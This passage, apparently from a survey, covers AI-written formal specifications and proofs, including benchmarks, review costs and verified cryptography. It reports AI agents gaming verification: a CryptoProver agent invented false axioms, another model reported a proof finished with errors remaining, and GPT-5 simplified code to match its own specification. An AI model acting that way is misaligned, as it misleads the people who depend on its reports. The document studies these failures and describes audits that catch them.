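*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to three texts: the code, the specification and a comment describing the program in ordinary language. Dafny checks that the code meets the specification. In five further checks, GPT-4 rebuilds one of the texts from another, and Clover compares the result with the original. It runs both versions of the code on five inputs, uses Dafny to prove that the two specifications are equivalent, and asks GPT-4 whether the two comments mean the same thing. Clover accepts a program only if it passes all six checks.

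The test set for Clover had 60 correct textbook programs, each with four faulty variants that Dafny alone would accept. With up to ten tries per check, Clover accepted 52 of the correct programs and none of the 240 faulty ones.

The formal comparison of specifications caught many of the weakened variants. In one group of 60, only the specification had been weakened. GPT-4 wrote new specifications from the comments, and Dafny's comparison rejected all 60. When GPT-4 instead wrote new comments from the weakened specifications and compared those with the originals, it rejected only 13, often failing to notice that a comment left something out. In another group, the specification and comment had been weakened together, and the formal comparison rejected only 30 of 60. Clover caught the rest through checks that involved the code.

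Sun, Sheng and colleagues designed these checks for small programs with exactly one correct output for each input. The checks also assume that the comment correctly describes what the user wants. If the code, specification and comment all describe an ascending sort, Clover accepts them even if the user wanted a descending one.

### Having a person read it

Only the user can say whether the list should be ascending or descending. A user who can't read Dafny needs the specification translated into ordinary language, which a model can do. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) used Grok 4 to translate specifications and Claude Sonnet 4 to compare the translations with the original problem descriptions. Claude judged that 83% of the translations matched.

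A translation can hide the mistake that the reader should find. If a model sees a method called Sort with only S1, it may write "returns the sorted list", because methods with that name usually do that. Clover replaces the method's name with "foo" before GPT-4 rebuilds code from a specification, and the same precaution makes sense before translating. It should also help to show the reader examples of outputs that the specification allows. Most people would notice a problem if they saw that it accepts an empty list for [3, 1, 2], but far fewer would notice a missing line.

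A model can also do the review. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) includes prompts for a model to write a Verus specification, review it against the requirement, and then write the code without changing the specification. This may catch some errors, but it can't replace the other checks. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge 191 of its own specifications that had compiled but failed a test, it approved 49 (26%).

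### When code and specification determine each other

VeriEquivBench needs neither a second specification nor a set of tests. Its equivalence score requires two proofs. The first is the ordinary one, that the code meets the specification. The second shows that the specification allows no output except the one the code returns. For Sort with only S1, the second check would look like this:

```
method CheckSort(s: seq<int>)
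{
  var r: seq<int> := *;      // any list at all
  assume forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j];
  var t := Sort(s);
  assert t == r;
}
```

The assertion fails. When Dafny checks a call, it uses the method's specification and not its body, so it can establish only that r and t are both in order. One could be [] and the other [1, 2, 3]. With S2 added to both, r and t must be the same list. Dafny would probably still need a lemma to prove this, because the argument requires induction. A good specification can therefore fail the check for lack of a proof.

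The benchmark has 2,389 problems, most of them from LeetCode. Zeng and colleagues tested models on separate, newly invented problems that the models can't have seen. Each model had four attempts to write the code and specification from a description. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 75.8% of the problems on CloverBench, which is older and simpler. On the new problems, about 74% of its programs had correct syntax, but it solved none. GPT-5 had the highest equivalence score, 2.65%. All these models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what the newest models can do.

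Many of GPT-5's few successes weren't real solutions. It had simplified the code, and the specification described the simplified code exactly. The main weakness of the score is that it accepts such pairs. For example, a Sort method that always returns an empty list, with the postcondition "r == []", would pass both proofs because the code and specification determine each other. Zeng and colleagues therefore add the translation step, which compares the specification with the original request.

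The score also rejects some acceptable specifications. If a user will accept any position where x occurs, the specification should allow several outputs, so the second proof will fail.

This affects how to read the scores of older benchmarks. Only 76% of the programs in DafnySynthesis, 61% in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench pass the check, which Zeng and colleagues see as a serious quality problem. One of their examples of a faulty specification is for a method that swaps the first and last elements of an array. They repaired it by adding a postcondition that the array's length stays the same, but an array's length can never change in Dafny, so the original specification was already complete. Some of the other failures may also be due to the check rather than the specifications.

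Zeng and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to write specifications for existing code, starting from Re:Form's fine-tuned model. On 54% of validation tasks, the model wrote a stronger specification than a deliberately weak baseline. Almost none of its specifications determined the code's output, so rewarding it for improving on the baseline didn't lead to complete specifications.

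### How well models write specifications

Agarwal and colleagues built 581 tasks from problems on Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The model receives the problem description and the input and output types, and it writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. It can run Verus and try three sample tests, within $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. The specification has to pass every test, including hidden ones. Some of the hidden tests are "hacks", inputs that contestants designed to break each other's programs.

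Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three large open models solved between 21.5% and 25.5%, and many of their failures were specifications that didn't compile. Some training on Verus syntax could therefore help with at least those failures.

A model that can write a program often can't state exactly what the program must do. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification, and the model solved 153 of them in Python, so the difficulty of the underlying problems doesn't explain most of the failures. The two tasks don't set quite the same standard, because the Python program never has to recognize an invalid input.

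CodeSpecBench has models, including smaller ones, write preconditions and postconditions as ordinary Python functions, which it runs without proving anything. It has 2,494 tasks on single functions from LeetCode and 500 on issues in real Python projects. For the real issues, it inserts the model's conditions around the functions that the fix changes, then runs the project's tests. The conditions must accept every test run on the fixed version and reject the runs that trigger the bug in the old one.

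The table gives percentages of tasks. The first three columns of results are for single functions, and all the models reasoned before answering.

| Model | Accepts everything valid | Rejects everything invalid | Both | Both, on real issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 71.5 | 22.1 | 15.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 75.5 | 25.7 | 16.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 80.1 | 34.4 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
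| Qwen3, 32 billion | 81.9 | 34.7 | 25.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.7 | 51.4 | 37.7 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.0 | 59.7 | 47.0 | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0 | 46.0 | 40.5 | 20.2 |

(Chen, Dai and colleagues call the second column "completeness", while Agarwal and colleagues call the same property "soundness", so the two papers' terms are easy to mix up.)

On single functions, the models mostly wrote specifications that were too weak. A project that trains a small model to write its own specifications should expect the same and collect plenty of invalid cases. But part of the weakness is specific to Python. A quarter of GPT-5-mini's failed tests involved an input of the wrong type, which Dafny or Rust would rule out automatically.

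On real issues, specifications often had the opposite problem and rejected valid cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's specifications rejected every invalid case in 57.2% of tasks but accepted every valid case in only 37.4%. Many misused other parts of the project or were too restrictive.

Even poor specifications helped to select better programs. Chen, Dai and colleagues had Qwen3 write ten programs for each problem and rank them by how well they met a specification it had also written. Choosing the top program instead of a random one raised the success rate from 59.4% to 62.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 71.2% to 73.9% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Neither model used reasoning.

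#### Contracts for C programs

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 303 C functions. VeriFast is a verifier that tracks which parts of memory each function may use. Each model received every function in three forms: with a plain-language description, with a formal contract (its preconditions and postconditions), and with a fuller contract that included details VeriFast needs. The model had to return a version that VeriFast would accept. Two researchers then compared each returned contract with the original.

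When the models started from ordinary language, 83% of their contracts were equivalent to the description or stronger, compared with 97% when they started from a formal contract and only had to preserve it. Of the 116 weakened contracts, 114 came from ordinary language. Proofs were much harder than contracts. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the functions overall and 24.6% of those that started from ordinary language.

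The 83% is much higher than most scores in the other two benchmarks, probably because the descriptions already followed the structure of a contract. For example, one function adds a number to the end of a linked list. Its description requires the input to be the head of a list without cycles and the result to be another such list, and the formal contract translates this directly. Neither mentions the added number, so a function that returned the list unchanged would meet the contract. The study would still count the contract as equivalent to its description.

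### Are specifications short enough to review?

One view is that people no longer need to read AI-written code because they can read the much shorter specification instead. Sorting supports this. S1 and S2 fit on two lines, and they stay the same whether the sorting method has ten lines or hundreds of lines of optimizations.

The opposite view is that most software has no such short description. A tax calculation, for instance, consists largely of special cases, and its specification has to list them all. Writing the specification is then much like writing the program, with as many chances to make a mistake.

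The specification sizes that Ma and colleagues report give some support to each view.

| Median per task | DafnyBench | SWE-Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of specification | 16 | 117 |
| Preconditions | 1 | 4 |
| Postconditions | 2 | 8 |

A person who knows Dafny can read 16 lines carefully in a few minutes. SWE-Proof's specifications, which describe fixes to real Python projects, are about seven times as long. They have only about a dozen conditions, so many of the other lines must define the terms used in those conditions. A reviewer has to check these definitions too, since an error in one changes the meaning of every condition that uses it. Ma and colleagues add that the specifications refer to concepts specific to each project.

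Neither benchmark is typical of software. Most DafnyBench programs are textbook algorithms or small libraries, which tend to have short descriptions. SWE-Proof's specifications come from an automated pipeline, and a person might have written shorter ones.

By Fan and colleagues' count, the VeriFast programs average 81 lines of specification for 43 lines of code. This supports the second view less than it seems to, because the count includes loop invariants, lemmas and other proof annotations, which a reviewer can skip since the verifier checks them. In the linked-list example, the contract takes two lines and the definitions it uses take five, compared with 16 lines of code.

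That contract is also short because it leaves out the function's main purpose, so a low line count doesn't show that a specification is easy to get right. Clover's test on another collection, with specifications written by people, supports this. Of the 33 small Dafny programs Clover could handle, six were faulty. In five, the comment contradicted the precondition, and in the sixth the postcondition was too weak.

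People also disagree about what a specification means. Fan's two raters scored only 0.38 for agreement on whether a contract had changed, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.73 for changes to the code. Most of the disputed contracts came from ordinary-language descriptions, which the raters had understood differently.

Reviewing the specification is therefore realistic for small, self-contained functions, if the reviewer also sees examples of what the specification accepts and rejects. For changes to large projects, the evidence better supports the second view. The best model in CodeSpecBench wrote an adequate specification for only a fifth of the benchmark's real issues, which come from the same collection that SWE-Proof builds on. A specification for such a change needs its own tests, much as the code would if it had no proof.

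## Using proof-writing models on AI-written code

A team that has models write much of its code can't review a full specification for every change. It can review specifications for only a few components, so it has to choose ones where a proof is worth the effort.

The best candidates have a job that somebody can state briefly and that rarely changes. A parser should accept exactly the files that a published format allows, and a cryptographic routine should compute the function that a standard defines. An access rule can be just as short:

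```
method MayRead(user: int, owner: int, readers: set<int>, deleted: bool)
    returns (allowed: bool)
  ensures allowed <==> !deleted && (user == owner || user in readers)
```

Only the owner and the listed readers may read a document, and nobody may read it once it has been deleted. The postcondition needs the double arrow because a method that always returned true would satisfy it with "<==", letting everyone read everything, and one that always returned false would satisfy it with "==>".

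The code for MayRead could repeat its postcondition, so proving it correct adds almost nothing. A proof adds more when the code is much more complicated than the rule, for example when readers belong to nested groups and the program keeps an index to find them quickly. A recommendation feed is a poor candidate for proof because people disagree about what it should show and often change their minds.

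### From a frozen specification to a release

| Step | What the team does | Evidence to record |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | Picks a component with short, stable requirements | The requirements, and all the code that will call the component |
| Specify | Has someone other than the code-writing model approve the specification | Who approved it, and examples that it accepts and rejects |
| Freeze | Locks the specification, the permitted axioms and the verifier's version | A hash, or digital fingerprint, of each locked file |
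| Write | Lets the model write code and proof in a sandbox | The model's version, its instructions, the logs and the cost |
| Audit | Runs the verifier on the whole project on a clean machine, and looks for changed specifications, new axioms and escape hatches | The full output and the list of axioms |
| Build | Compiles the audited source without further edits | The source version, the compiler version and a hash of the result |
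| Test | Tests whatever the proof leaves out | A list of the unproved parts, with test results |

A model may draft the specification, but the person who approves it should first try it on examples. For MayRead, one example should have an owner ask for a deleted document.

A team can easily ship an unverified program by accident if a developer fixes a small problem directly in the Go code that Dafny's compiler produced. The fix belongs in the Dafny source and requires a new audit.

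For MayRead, the unproved parts include the login code that supplies the user's number. A search page that shows excerpts from documents without calling MayRead would also bypass the rule, and no proof about MayRead would reveal this.

Later changes need the same audit. Bhargavan's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) explains that Cryspen, a company that makes verified cryptographic software, reruns its proofs before merging any change. Fixes to the verifier are another reason to repeat the audit. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made a bogus proof look checked in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

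This procedure works the same way for small and large models, because the audit doesn't depend on which model wrote the proof. A team could try a small model first and give a larger one only the proofs the first fails to complete.

### A trial on cryptographic code

Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure on existing code in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*. Their system, CryptoProver, used a coding agent to verify curve25519-dalek, the Rust library behind Dalek-Bench. People had written the contracts for the library's public functions. The executable code stayed the same, so the trial tested the freezing and audit steps but not code written by a model.

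In an early version, most of the agent's rules were only in its prompt. After running for 52 hours at a cost of $1,452, the agent reported success on 97.1% of the library. A manual audit then found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms it had made up, ten of them false for some inputs. One such axiom stated that any bytes at all are the compressed form of any point on the curve. In five other cases, a new proof had broken proofs in neighboring modules.

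The prompt had forbidden both. It had also forbidden changes to the specification, but a script enforced that rule, and the agent followed it in all 451 rounds. The final version of CryptoProver therefore enforces every rule by script. It checks for the problems listed in the table and also rejects a round if the agent edits the checking tools, breaks another module's proof or looks up the original proof in the project's version history.

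With Claude Fable 5, this version completed the proof in 11.4 hours for $467. On a fresh machine, Verus reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors, and all 48 axioms in the proof came from the library that people had supplied. The same model without CryptoProver's tools and checks stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117. Its output reported the proof as finished, but seven errors remained. Its last completed checks covered single modules, and its check of the whole library was still running when it stopped. The audit should therefore cover the whole project.

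The original work took three people five months. Sun, Fong and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with the agent's 11.4 hours, because people had already supplied the contracts, many basic lemmas and the order in which to prove things. The researchers also tuned the checks on this library and chose it partly because it had a human proof to compare against. The agent ran on large commercial models, so the trial doesn't show whether a small model could do the same work.

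### What a failed proof can reveal

A prover can also look for bugs in code that nobody plans to verify completely. Mistral AI tried this with Leanstral 1.5 on 57 repositories. Aeneas translated the Rust code into Lean, and Leanstral inferred the code's intended behavior from the code itself and wrote properties that should hold. It then made four attempts to prove each property. If all four failed, it made four attempts to prove the property's negation.

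Proving a property's negation is much more informative than failing to prove the property. If the property is supposed to hold for every input, the usual way to prove its negation is to name an input that breaks it. A person can then run the original program on that input.

One of the bugs was in varinteger, a library that decodes numbers stored in a "zigzag" format. The format stores 0, −1, 1 and −2 as 0, 1, 2 and 3, so an odd number n decodes to −(n + 1)/2. For the largest 64-bit number, n + 1 doesn't fit in 64 bits. A debug build crashes on this input, and a release build silently returns a wrong number. Mistral AI argues that testing would typically miss such a case, but many testers routinely try the largest value.

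The search flagged 47 violated properties, and 11 of these pointed to real bugs, five of which nobody had reported on GitHub. The other 36 flags, about 77%, were false alarms. Mistral AI doesn't explain the false alarms. If Lean accepted a proof of each violation, the most likely cause is that the properties Leanstral wrote didn't match what the programmers intended. For example, a property might require a function to work on inputs that no caller passes.

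Someone would have to read about nine flags for each new bug, which may be acceptable for code that handles untrusted files. The number of bugs the search missed is unknown, because Mistral AI doesn't report how many properties were neither proved nor refuted. A property that the model infers from faulty code may also describe the fault as intended behavior.

### Repairing an old proof

Verified programs need maintenance even when their code stays the same, because prover upgrades can break old proofs. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes such a case. Ochem, the chief product officer of SPARK's developer AdaCore, had proved seven years earlier that some SPARK code for moving data between memory buffers was correct. The latest prover no longer accepted his proof, and he expected the repair to take several days.

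He gave a coding agent the program, the tools and his original blog post about the proof. After some discussion of the strategy and a few hints, the agent worked for about an hour and restored the proof. He then asked it to make the proof easier to check, and it cut the prover's time limit from 600 seconds to 120. The prover, rather than the model, took up most of the running time.

The task was favorable because the code was already correct and its assertions contained much of the reasoning that the new proof needed. This is also a single success, reported by someone whose company sells the tools. But the task fits annotation repair well, and the agent could rerun the prover after every edit. Ochem would still check the compiled code and its behavior at run time. SPARK makes part of this easier because the proof's assertions can also run as checks during testing.

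### The case for proving far more software

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make verification mainstream, mainly by making it much cheaper. His example is seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. By 2009, proving it correct had taken 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of C. For most software, he argues, bugs have cost less than such a proof, so developers have had little reason to write one. If models can write proofs, verification could cost less than the bugs it prevents.

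Kleppmann also thinks that AI-written code increases the need for proofs, which could replace human review. He isn't worried about models inventing nonsensical proofs, because the proof checker would reject them. He concedes that writing the specification will then be the hard part, but he thinks this is far easier than writing a proof by hand.

The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) reports that investors put $200 million into Axiom, a company with about 20 employees, at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Axiom trained its prover on mathematics and says the skill transferred to verifying code, citing high benchmark scores. Its chief executive, Carina Hong, expects further gains from training on code itself.

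Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who worked on CryptoProver, also co-founded &Truth, a start-up building AI to verify software. He told Cade Metz of *The New York Times* that the formal methods behind recent proofs of major mathematical conjectures can also be applied to software. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a joint project with Math, Inc. that aims to cut verification time from person-years to person-days, but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown this at scale.

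CryptoProver is good evidence that proofs are getting easier to produce, at least for cryptographic code that already has contracts. It doesn't measure how hard those contracts are to write, which Kleppmann expects to become the difficult part.

### What the doubters expect to remain

Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the reporter of the Axiom story that it isn't always possible to specify what correct code is. The article's example is a social media service, which has to handle the behavior of millions of users. In mathematics the difference between right and wrong is clear, but nobody has defined correct behavior for much of what such a service does.

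Metz also objects on security grounds that designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people use an application, and attackers can exploit what the designers didn't foresee. Defenders have to list the properties they want to prove, and an attacker can use anything missing from the list. Suppose a program with a verified MayRead answers "not allowed" for documents that exist and "not found" for those that don't. An attacker can then find out which documents exist without reading any of them.

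The two sides mostly have different software in mind. Bhargavan writes that most bugs in cryptographic libraries such as OpenSSL are memory errors, wrong results or leaks through side channels, and that tools like F* can rule out the first two. Some of the properties to be proved, such as never reading outside an array, apply to every program. Nobody has to work out what a particular application is for to state them, so the objection about requirements that can't be stated doesn't apply.

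For software as a whole, the answer depends on how much damage comes from bugs that violate such general properties and how much comes from bugs that violate unwritten requirements, including ones nobody could write down. Neither side offers a measurement.

### Four ways assurance can get worse

A proof can do harm if it makes people trust a program more than the proof justifies. This could happen if a program is labeled "verified" when its specification is weak, if the same model wrote the specification, code and proof, if the proof covers only the program's core, or if reviewers stop reading the code. The evidence is stronger for some of these risks than for others.

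Weak and faulty specifications occur in practice. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two of Cryspen's cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Four were in the verified specification and proof code. One of these was a wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys. Another was a wrong description of multiplication in ML-DSA, a digital signature method. This error undermined the proofs that relied on that description.

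Bhargavan, of Cryspen, wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, disputes this. The two companies are in open conflict, so an independent review of the four findings would be valuable. But Bhargavan himself reports that the specifications of HACL*, an older library he worked on, turned out to be wrong twice in nine years.

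Calling code "proved correct" can also suggest more than the theorem establishes. In a presentation, the developers of Lean (2026) claim that an AI "proved the code correct" in lean-zip, and they show the theorem that decompressing compressed data returns the original. Taken alone, this theorem would also hold for two functions that copy the data unchanged. The program passed a test suite and has other proofs, but a user can't learn that from the words "proved correct". A blog post from the Ethereum Foundation discusses gaps that people later found around another system verified in Lean, and recommends stating more clearly in public what such proofs cover.

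When one model writes the specification, code and proof, it can make its own task easier. The evidence comes from experiments, not released products. In ATLAS, repeated corrections weakened specifications, and GPT-5 passed some VeriEquivBench tasks by writing simplified code and a matching specification. CryptoProver's agent made up axioms, which had a similar effect.

A model can still safely write specifications for internal functions. Suppose MayRead calls a helper that searches the groups, and the model gives the helper a postcondition that is too weak. Dafny uses only the helper's contract when it verifies MayRead, so it can't prove MayRead's frozen postcondition. Verification doesn't catch bad axioms this way, so the audit has to compare them with the permitted list.

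The evidence is strongest for bugs in the unverified code around a verified core. Nine of the 13 vulnerabilities Kobeissi reported were in unverified code. One mixed up the order of bytes on some platforms and caused decryption failures in Signal. HACL* contains 135,000 lines generated from verified source and only 1,800 lines of supporting C code without proofs, yet Bhargavan reports that users more commonly found bugs in those 1,800 lines than in the specifications.

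The code surrounding the verified core could have had the same bugs if the core had not been verified, so they don't show that verification made these libraries worse. Bhargavan argues that verification helps reviewers by leaving them much less code to search. It does harm only if users assume the proof covers everything. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but noted differences in how the two projects documented their limits and reran their proofs.

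CryptoProver's second result shows how precise such documentation has to be. The system also verified an implementation of the encryption method ChaCha20 in 15 minutes for $4.14. The proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions that use special processor instructions. If a user's computer selects one of the faster versions, it runs unverified code, even though the library's proof is correct.

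Proofs may reduce how much code reviewers read, but this is still a conjecture. Kleppmann looks forward to a time when nobody has to read AI-written code, just as hardly anyone reads the machine code a compiler produces. But a compiler has to preserve the behavior of the whole source program, while a model only has to meet the specification, which leaves any behavior it doesn't cover unconstrained. Bhargavan writes that manual review and testing often found the bugs in verified libraries, so reading less code would probably leave more bugs undiscovered.

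The blogger at kirancodes.me hid lean-zip's theorems from the bug-hunting agent because of a similar risk, that the agent might give up early if it knew the code was verified. The blogger didn't test whether it would. A team could test this on its own reviewers by planting a fault in unverified code, telling only half of them that the core has a proof, and comparing how many in each half find the fault.

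### Resting the safety of AI on proofs

Some researchers want to use proofs on a much larger scale. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that advanced AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. Barrett is one of the co-authors. The guarantee has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
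- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't

A program proof has the same structure, but the world it describes is much simpler. For Find, that world is an array and a few variables, and Dafny's rules describe how they change. A proof about a system that controls a power grid would need a model of the equipment, the weather and the people who use electricity.

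The main criticism concerns this difference. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson cites the Perseverance Mars lander. According to a passage quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the guarantee covered only the lander's software, not the physical process of landing or a short circuit in the computer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

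The reply to these critics is that a model can be useful without being exact. If it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, a proof can rely on that limit as long as the real temperature never exceeds it. A monitor can compare the predictions with measurements and switch to a simpler backup system if they disagree. Somebody still has to establish that the limit holds, which for the physical world takes measurement as well as proof.

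Models that write program proofs could help with the software in this plan, such as the monitor and the backup controller. Their results so far offer little evidence about the world model, because their specifications concern things like numbers, lists and bytes. A proof about one program also doesn't restrict the model that wrote it, which can still write a harmful program when nobody asks for a proof.
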